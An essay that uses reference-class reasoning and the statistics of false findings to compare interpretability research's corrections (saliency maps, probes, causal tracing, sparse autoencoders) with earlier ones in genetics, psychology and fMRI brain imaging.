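# Correction cycles in other sciences and what they suggest about interpretability

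## What does it mean to judge a field by its reference class?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour, mainly by examining the network's internal activations and weights. In the last few years, researchers have had to scale back several of the field's best-known findings and methods. Other sciences, including brain imaging, human genetics, psychology and cancer research, went through similar corrections earlier. Some of the corrected work grew into dependable science, and some disappeared. One way to judge where interpretability is heading is to compare it with those earlier cases. Forecasters call this reference-class reasoning. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a present one to help predict its outcome.

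### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network is a very large piece of arithmetic built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a number called its activation. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little over a vast number of examples until the output is good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Anyone with access to the computer can read every weight and activation, but there may be billions of them and none is labelled.

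Someone who knew the mechanism behind a behaviour could predict what a system will do in an untried situation, monitor it for signs of danger, or change one behaviour without affecting the rest. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Scientific curiosity is another reason to study mechanisms. One small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, an unusual way to add, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

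Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a single decision, such as a network's labelling of a photograph as "dog". The result is usually a saliency map, an image in which the brightest pixels are those with the most influence. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether particular information can be read from them. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, in which the activations are averaged over many contexts involving cats and the result, something like 0.8, 0 and 0.35, is treated as a direction. The closer the activations on a new text are to that direction, the more likely the text is to involve cats. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but because probes detect correlations, it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

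Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious, since it aims to take the network apart and describe what each piece does. Researchers started with single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons give only three such pairs, but a thousand give almost half a million. To untangle the overlaps, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A circuit is a larger object, a subset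 of the network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour.

All such descriptions are hypotheses until someone tests them, and the test results have been disappointing. Astral Codex Ten describes optimism in 2023 and renewed confusion by 2024–2025, when, among other setbacks, teams that mapped the same network produced different maps.

### The outside view and its weak point

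Researchers know the most about their own field when it is in that position, but there is some reason to distrust their forecasts because they are so close to the work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the classic example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, what had happened to other teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He ranked their own team slightly below average. The book took another eight years. Fox already knew about the other teams when he wrote down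 his own estimate, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the team's way of forecasting the inside view, because it worked from the particulars of the project. Fox's answer took the outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out. Their *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American defence research agency, sets out a forecasting procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand and judges how predictable such cases are. The forecaster then moves the estimate towards the class average, and moves it further the less predictable the cases are. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people who know a case closely, or are intensely involved in it, tend to overlook the relevance of the class.

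They acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and that attention to past cases protects against wildly unrealistic forecasts but doesn't guarantee accurate ones. Kahneman likewise considers the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and he defends the outside view only when the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

A forecast can depend on which reference class is chosen. To forecast the sales of a new novel, a publisher could look at the author's other books, at books on the same topic or at hardcover novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky note that the widest class has the best statistics but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison, while the author's own books are the natural comparison but may be too few to show the range of possible sales. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem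 of choosing a class affects most accounts of what probability is, including those that do not define it as a frequency.

Choosing a reference class is especially hard for interpretability because the field resembles several others. Its researchers infer function from patterns of activity, as brain imagers do. They also search very large numbers of candidates for the few that matter, much as geneticists do, and they use the tools and habits of machine learning. Someone who compares interpretability with the study of "candidate genes", most of which proved to be false leads, will be pessimistic, while someone who compares it with human genetics as a whole will be hopeful, even though that history includes the candidate genes.

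*Reference Class Forecasting* (Conversable Economist, 2023) quotes Kahneman deferring to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford as the expert on choosing a reference class. Kahneman said Flyvbjerg would probably advise picking more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree. That is a good reason to look at half a dozen sciences instead of one, but it does not make them a statistical sample. Fox could put a rough percentage on failure because he knew of a number of teams doing nearly the same job. These sciences differ from each other about as much as they differ from interpretability, and they come to mind partly because their corrections became famous. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* cautions that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what interpretability is. Past corrections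 can supply a list of things that went wrong and of the conditions under which researchers put them right, and we can then check directly whether interpretability meets those conditions.

### Claims, programmes and fields

People disagree over genetics partly because they are comparing things of different sizes. The smallest thing that can fail is a claim, such as that a certain gene variant raises the risk of depression, or that a certain SAE feature stands for God. A research programme is a line of work with shared core assumptions and methods, such as looking for disease genes by testing a few that seem biologically plausible, or explaining networks with SAEs. It contains many claims and can survive the loss of some of them. A field, such as human genetics or interpretability, contains several programmes and can survive the loss of one.

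A whole field could in principle have no true effects to find and still look healthy from a distance. Ioannidis (2005), a medical researcher whose essay *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* set off much of the later debate, imagines a literature that links 60 nutrients to a certain tumour when none of them affects it. Studies in this "null field" would report risks 1.2 to 1.4 times higher for the people who eat the most of a nutrient. These effects would look respectable, but they would measure only the bias of the research.

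A correction is a published result showing that an accepted finding or method supports less than researchers had claimed. Corrections are normal, and counting them reveals little about a field's health, since a field that never checks its work will have none. A field or programme has matured if, after correction, it produces findings that replicate, accumulate and are useful to outsiders. A finding replicates when other people find it again in new data. Findings accumulate when later work builds on them and would fail if they were wrong. Usefulness to outsiders is the hardest condition to fake, because a drug company or a hospital has no stake in the method's reputation.

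A programme has collapsed if its central effects did not survive adequate tests and most researchers left it. Both conditions are necessary because researchers sometimes leave a sound programme for something more fashionable, and sometimes stay for years with one whose effects have failed. The tests must be adequate because a small or careless study can miss a real effect. Plenty of work has been corrected and has not collapsed, but is not yet dependable.

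### How often is a significant finding true?

Many corrections in the older sciences involve the same statistical ideas. Suppose a researcher compares people who carry a gene variant with people who do not, and finds more illness in one group. Chance alone produces some difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the variant has no effect. When it falls below an agreed significance threshold, usually 0.05, the researcher calls the result statistically significant. A significant result where there is no effect is a false positive. At a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect will produce a false positive. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect, and it rises with sample size and effect size.

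Running more tests produces more false positives, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons. Twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. Ioannidis considers a study of 100,000 gene variants, with 60 per cent power, in which perhaps ten variants affect the risk of schizophrenia. About six of those ten will come out significant, and so will about 5,000 of the others. A variant that just passes the threshold has roughly a 12 in 10,000 chance of affecting the risk.

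The study fails because true hypotheses are so rare among those it tests. The probability, before a test, that a hypothesis chosen for testing is true is the prior, written π. The share of significant findings that are true is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it follows from the prior by counting. Out of N hypotheses, Nπ are true, and a share of them equal to the power will come out significant. The remaining N(1 − π) are false, and a share of them equal to the false-positive rate will come out significant as well. The PPV is the number of true positives divided by the number of all positives:

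PPV = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Dividing top and bottom by the false-positive rate, and writing Λ for power divided by false-positive rate, gives the compact form:

PPV = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π)

A true hypothesis is Λ times as likely as a false one to produce a significant result. Pauker (2005) had already pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that the calculation is just the odds before the study multiplied by Λ.

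If studies test 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 0.10, power of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.05, 100 of the hypotheses are true and the studies detect 35 of them. Of the 900 false ones, 45 come out significant by chance. So 35 of the 80 significant findings are true, a PPV of about 0.44. In the formula, Λ is 7 and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) gives the same figure. More of the significant findings are false than true, although nobody in the example has done anything wrong.

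A bigger sample helps less than one would expect. Even if the sample is large enough for the studies to detect all 100 true effects, the 45 false positives remain, because the threshold alone determines their number. The PPV is then 100/145, or about 0.69, and a larger sample cannot raise it further at that threshold. Ioannidis made the general argument about priors, power and false findings. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, preprint, March 2026) states the ceiling explicitly and describes it as implicit in Ioannidis's earlier essay. The table applies the formula to other priors at the 0.05 threshold.

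| Prior | PPV at power 0.35 | PPV at power 0.80 | Ceiling for any sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Two changes get past the ceiling. One is a stricter threshold, which geneticists adopted when they began to search the whole genome. The other is replication, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, soon after Ioannidis's essay. If researchers accept a claim only when two independent studies both find it, Λ is squared. In the worked example, Λ rises from 7 to 49 and the PPV from 0.44 to about 0.84. This holds only if the studies really are independent and those that fail to find the effect are counted too.

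Flexible analysis lowers the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of significant findings that are true. A researcher who tries several reasonable analyses and reports the one that came out significant has a real false-positive rate well above the nominal 0.05. In Pollanen's illustration, with a prior of 0.10 and power of 0.80, raising that rate from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the PPV from 0.64 to 0.31.

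Pollanen also extends the formula from single claims to research programmes. Follow-up studies build on published findings, some of them false, so the prior for the next round is the current PPV multiplied by the chance that a follow-up hypothesis is true when its parent finding is. If that chance multiplied by Λ is 1 or less, the PPV falls towards zero over successive rounds. At a Λ of 7, more than one in seven follow-ups to true findings must be true to prevent this. The model is deliberately simple and holds Λ constant, but it shows how a programme's findings could become less reliable while its researchers kept reporting significant results at every step.

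### What the formula leaves out

The prior is an assumption, because nobody can observe what share of a field's hypotheses are true before they are tested. Pollanen treats 0.10 as a calibration value for psychology before its reforms, consistent with scenarios in Ioannidis's essay. At the same power, a prior of 0.05 gives a PPV of 0.27 and a prior of 0.20 gives 0.64. Pollanen's figures imply that about 36 per cent of significant findings would replicate, which matches what a large psychology project found in 2015. The match is weaker support for those figures than it looks because, as Pollanen concedes, other combinations of prior and power fit about as well.

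Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that the original essay had not proved its claim that most findings are false. The only kinds of study that came out more likely true than not were those to which Ioannidis had assigned a prior probability of one half or more. His model also recorded only whether a result was significant, so a p-value of 0.001 was treated the same as one of 0.049. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply under the same main title, answered that his equations accept any threshold and that a great many published results do lie close to 0.05. That is a fair answer on p-values, but the essay is still not a proof, because its conclusion depends on the assumed priors even though its arithmetic is sound.

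The formula covers only yes-or-no claims of significance. Both it and the ceiling assume that a hypothesis is either true or false, a framework that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* re-examines. In many sciences the sensible question is how large an effect is, and researchers who estimate effect sizes, or who use the full strength of their evidence, can learn more from the same data than the ceiling allows. Interpretability fits these assumptions even less well. Whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour is usually a matter of degree, and the evidence often consists of examples and interventions without p-values, so there is no obvious value for Λ. One can still ask how many candidate explanations the researchers considered, and how often their method would have produced an equally convincing explanation that was false.

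## Which interpretability claims have been corrected?

Researchers can find out how often a method produces convincing but false explanations by running it on a null model, which is a system or dataset known to lack the effect. For a neural network, the obvious choice is the same network with random weights, because it has learned nothing. Researchers have tested saliency maps, probes and SAEs this way, and each time some of the method's apparent successes also appeared in the random network. They have also compared interpretability methods with simpler ways of doing the same job, and the results have undermined claims about the methods at least as much.

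### Saliency maps

Saliency maps became popular largely because they looked right. When a network labeled a photograph as a junco, the map would highlight the bird, and people would conclude that they had seen the reason for the label. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and redrew the maps at each step. Maps from GradCAM changed as more layers were randomized, and so did plain gradient maps, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Maps from two popular related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when no learned weights remained.

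They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, because there is no real link between image and label for a map to reveal. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to the maps that had failed. Viewers had probably been impressed by the outlines of the objects in the photographs.

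Some results depended on how one compared the maps. With integrated gradients, another common method, the bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. But when they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once, which someone comparing the pictures by eye would have missed.

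A weakness of the test is that its result depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. The 2018 result therefore doesn't show that the method fails on every task. Passing doesn't show that a map is correct either, since nobody knows what the correct map would be. Researchers went on publishing saliency maps, and some now run the test on their own maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, does so for a new image classifier.

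### Probes and labelled neurons

In the late 2010s researchers used probes to argue that language networks had learned grammar, because a probe could read a word's part of speech from the activations with very high accuracy. But probes also did surprisingly well on networks with random weights. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, and a flexible probe with enough examples can memorise which patterns go with which part of speech.

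In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task for checking probe results. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". Complicated probes were much less selective than linear ones that did about equally well on the real task, so the complicated probes' high accuracy was weaker evidence about the network.

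The claim that survives is modest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and puts a successful probe near the bottom. But presence is enough for some jobs. A company can detect dangerous requests without knowing whether its network uses the information that identifies them, and probes have become hard to outperform for this kind of work.

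A similar problem affected the labels researchers gave to single neurons after reading the sentences that activated them most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's apparent meaning could depend on the dataset those sentences came from. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives polysemanticity as a possible explanation. Someone who searches only one dataset sees a clean pattern and has no reason to suspect that another dataset would show a different one.

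In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that causal interventions, which were expected to reveal what a component does, can also mislead. A researcher who overwrites the activations along one direction may get the expected change in output through a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. They called this an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even sensible explanations would count as illusions under this definition. They dispute the label and some of the experiments, but it still doesn't follow that a component normally produces a behaviour just because changing the component changes the behaviour.

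### Where a network keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) claimed to have found where a language model stores facts. They used a method called causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and added noise to the name of the subject until the model lost the answer. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. These states were mostly in the middle layers. When the team rewrote weights in those layers, the model produced a new "fact" in place of the old one, which seemed to confirm the location.

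In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layers to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where it gives the strongest signal. They compared the tracing signal with edit success for each fact and found almost no relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

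Editing still worked, and causal tracing still measured which restored states are enough to recover an answer, but Hase and colleagues had removed the reason for thinking that tracing guided editing. Identifying the cause of a behaviour remains difficult more generally. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that several distinct features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause.

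### What people hoped for from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had the largest rise in popularity of any interpretability method, and the most public decline. In 2023 two teams, one of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced them as a way to find the directions in a language model that represent simple concepts. The blog essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes how quickly the idea spread. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its Claude model with a strengthened feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge constantly.

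The most ambitious researchers hoped for a complete list of the concepts a model uses, which people could then search for signs of danger. Others wanted a rough but useful tool. Nobody has a verified list of the concepts inside a language model to compare against, so researchers judged SAEs by indirect measures. One was how accurately an SAE could reconstruct the original activations. Another was an automated interpretability score. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of them. The score measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where else the feature will be active.

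### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the null-model test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made several versions of each model in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the ordinary trained model. In others, they replaced the weights with random numbers, sometimes keeping the learned table that turns words into activations. In another, the input was fresh noise for every word, so a repeated word had a different input each time. They trained SAEs on every version and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

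The noise version scored close to chance, as it should. The random networks scored about as well as the trained one in many settings, especially in the larger models. So a high score could not show that an SAE had found anything the network had learned.

The features did differ. In the random networks, they tended to respond to a single word or word fragment at every depth. In the trained network, they became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if it was building more abstract concepts. A single-word feature is easy to describe, and a description like "the word *serendipitous*" predicts its activations very well. The score doesn't penalise triviality. Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and that a random network may simply pass this structure on.

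Their result appears to conflict with earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic's team ran a random control on a one-layer model, and the scores distinguished the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in small models. The 2023 check was therefore the right one, but the network was too small to reveal the problem. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts don't correspond to rare symbols the way useful words do.

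According to the essay on the SAE bubble, Heap and colleagues showed that automated descriptions of SAE features are still poor, a problem that better language models will fix. That is a fair reading of their experiment, but a later one is harder to explain this way because its measurements don't use automated descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the network, freezing one of the SAE's two halves before training. When five features at a time were used to detect a concept, the frozen versions did only 3 to 8 per cent worse than fully trained SAEs. Another version, which allowed small adjustments to its random directions, reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better.

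### SAEs against simple baselines

A method can pass every control and still perform worse than a simpler method, called a baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against baselines on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The baselines were probes trained directly on the activations, using five standard techniques. The SAE probes used only the features that differed most between the two classes.

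The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's available methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then applied it to separate test data. If they had instead tried many SAEs and reported the best, luck alone would have made SAEs look good. With plenty of data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

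Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average gain from SAEs when they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare or flipped up to half the labels. SAEs had a better chance in difficult conditions like these, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts ought to be less prone to learning misleading patterns. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, ordinary probes generally did better than SAE probes. One SAE probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments.

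The team had wanted SAEs to win, and they admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the project, that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

The Golden Gate demonstration had made steering, which changes a model's output by changing its activations, famous. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. The detection test measured how well each method distinguished texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. In the steering test, a language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the combined score penalized failure on any of the three. The table gives some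 of the averages. LoRA is a form of retraining that takes relatively little compute, and "difference in means" subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
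| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

SAEs did much worse at detection than a method that only counts words. Much of that failure came from wrong feature labels, since detection rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, but this did not improve steering. A method's detection and steering scores can differ widely, as with the linear probe, which was nearly the best at detection and nearly the worst at steering.

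Wu and colleagues conceded that poor automatic labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' results, and Jørgensen and Hansen tried different labels in 2026. They labelled features by matching them with the tags that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". With these labels, SAEs steered about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench in several forums, though still worse than prompting. This improves on 0.165, but the comparison favours SAEs. AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Prompting also scored higher with their simpler labels than it had in AxBench, and LoRA might have too, but they didn't rerun it. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that the standard labels had hidden this. However, the method relies on labelled data, and part of the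 original appeal of SAEs was that they needed none.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published negative results on SAEs and announced that they were making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team had released one of the main public collections of SAEs, so this criticism came from inside the field.

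They tested whether probes could detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar examples. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the SAE was discarding relevant information.

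SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. While inspecting the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one for question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team cleaned the data before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler tools as well.

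Smith and colleagues said their own results alone would not have made them change course. Accumulated negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, with few clear successes, persuaded them. This evidence is a little weaker than the number of papers suggests, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind project and the study of 113 tasks. The AxBench team, at Stanford, was separate and tested a different use.

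The essay on the SAE bubble calls the reaction against SAEs an overcorrection. Its author argues that many SAE features are interpretable and that SAEs are the best attempt so far to break a model's activity into concepts. The author adds that researchers tracing a circuit can treat what an SAE misses as a separate error component, and if that error matters a lot, they know not to trust the explanation. The author also admits that SAEs explain only about 80 per cent of the variation in activations and never helped with the author's own research. DeepMind's position was closer to this than the word "abandoned" suggests, since Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They differed from the essay's author on how much of the field's effort SAEs deserved.

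By 2026 SAEs had settled into roughly that role. Shi and colleagues conclude that features recovered by SAEs and related methods are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. Lee and colleagues don't consider such interventions reliable enough for debugging a model, because the effect of steering varies from input to input and the features depend on the data used to train the SAE. They cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

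### Four kinds of error

The corrections to saliency maps, early probes and automated interpretability scores all exposed a missing control. Researchers had not run the method on a suitable system with nothing in it to find, or had run it only on a small one. This is the easiest error to fix, because random networks take little effort to make. Discouragingly, seven years passed before researchers applied the saliency-map test to SAEs in large models.

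Evaluations of SAE probing and steering used weak baselines, which made the methods look more useful than they were. Losing to a stronger baseline doesn't make an SAE's explanations false, since a feature could correspond to something real in the network and still be a worse detector than a linear probe. The loss still matters because there are no known correct explanations to check against, and practical usefulness was supposed to serve as the test instead.

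Researchers made sound measurements in work on causal tracing, labelled neurons and interventions on a chosen direction, but they concluded too much from them. For example, they treated evidence about which states could restore an answer as evidence about where to change it, or a neuron's behaviour in one dataset as its meaning everywhere. Probes belong in this group as well as among the claims that lacked controls, since even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present.

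A false theory would be more serious than any of these errors, which better controls and baselines can fix without abandoning the research programme. The obvious candidate is the idea that a network works with a definite set of simple concepts which a good enough SAE would recover. If that idea is false, better SAEs will not help. Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs come anywhere near such a set, and they are unsure whether one exists. Their experiment cannot settle the question, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or it may be one and the SAEs learned those concepts badly.

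## How did brain scans produce false findings?

Brain imagers and interpretability researchers both take a huge number of measurements inside a system, with no list of correct answers to check the results against. The main tool of brain imaging is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active brain cells draw in oxygen-rich blood, and a scanner can detect the change because blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries. Hirschhorn and Schonberg (2025) explain in *Replication* that researchers consider this signal to be coupled to neural activity. The evidence is indirect because the scanner measures blood, and researchers infer neural activity from it.

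The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and records a value for each about every two seconds. A brain contains roughly 50,000 voxels if each is three millimetres wide, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. A volunteer alternates between a task and rest, and software tests each voxel separately for a rise in signal during the task. The coloured patches on a published brain image mark the voxels that passed this test. Between 2009 and 2016, researchers showed that common ways of choosing those voxels, and of measuring how strongly they respond, could produce false findings from noise.

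### The dead salmon

If a scan contains only noise, the expected number of false voxels is the number tested multiplied by the significance threshold. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, early fMRI researchers commonly used a threshold of 0.001 at each voxel. This is 50 times stricter than the usual 0.05, but still far too lenient for this many tests. The last column of the table gives the Bonferroni-corrected threshold, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests and keeps the chance of even one false voxel below 5 per cent.

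| Voxels tested | False voxels expected at 0.05 | False voxels expected at 0.001 | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,064 (a salmon) | 403 | 8 | 0.0000062 |
| 60,000 (a human brain) | 3,000 | 60 | 0.00000083 |
| 130,000 (a whole scan) | 6,500 | 130 | 0.00000038 |

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead 18-inch salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. The photographs appeared for ten seconds each, with twelve seconds of rest in between. They presented the experiment in a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*.

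Bennett and colleagues used the 0.001 threshold without any correction, and required at least three adjacent significant voxels. Sixteen voxels were significant, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, but sixteen is not very surprising, because false positives tend to occur in clumps. Neighbouring voxels have similar noise, especially after the routine step of smoothing the image.

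Bennett and colleagues then repeated the test with two standard corrections. One limits the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the scan. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as active. No active voxels remained with either limit at 5 per cent, or when they relaxed the limits to 25 per cent.

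Every major fMRI software package already included corrections that gave the right answer for the salmon, so the result does not show that fMRI is useless. But many researchers weren't using those corrections. In the journal article that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 fMRI studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple comparisons, as had 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. They suspected that researchers did not want to lose results, because correction lowers statistical power. They added that some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on how each turned out. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he was trying to reach the "minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics". A survey of 241 studies from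 2007 to 2012, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 41 per cent reported no formal correction.

### Circular analysis

A researcher can correct for multiple comparisons, find a voxel that does respond, and still be badly wrong about how strongly it responds. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, published by Edward Vul and colleagues in 2009, examined studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Neither measurement is consistent enough to allow correlations that high. The correlation between two measures cannot on average exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated. If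 a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a scan 0.7, the limit is about 0.75, even if the trait and the brain activity are perfectly linked.

Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in 55 articles. More than half had correlated every voxel's activity with the personality score, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation in those voxels.

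This procedure can turn noise into a strong correlation. Suppose a team scans 16 people, measures 10,000 voxels in each, and compares every voxel with an unrelated personality score. With only 16 people, a correlation must be about 0.74 or larger, in either direction, to be significant at 0.001. About ten voxels will pass that threshold by chance. Roughly half of them will have positive correlations, which will average about 0.78. The team could then report a very strong link between the brain and personality. If it scanned 16 new people and looked at the same voxels, the average correlation would be close to zero.

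Circular analysis means choosing data by a criterion and then measuring the effect on the same data. It inflates the estimate for the selected voxels, because a voxel is more likely to be selected if noise happens to strengthen its apparent effect. Bennett and colleagues distinguished this from the error their salmon study demonstrated, which was failing to correct for multiple comparisons and so letting false voxels into the selection. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, also in 2009, called circular analysis "double dipping" and treated it as a problem for neuroscience generally, beyond correlations with personality. The remedy is to choose the voxels with one half of the data and measure the effect with the other half.

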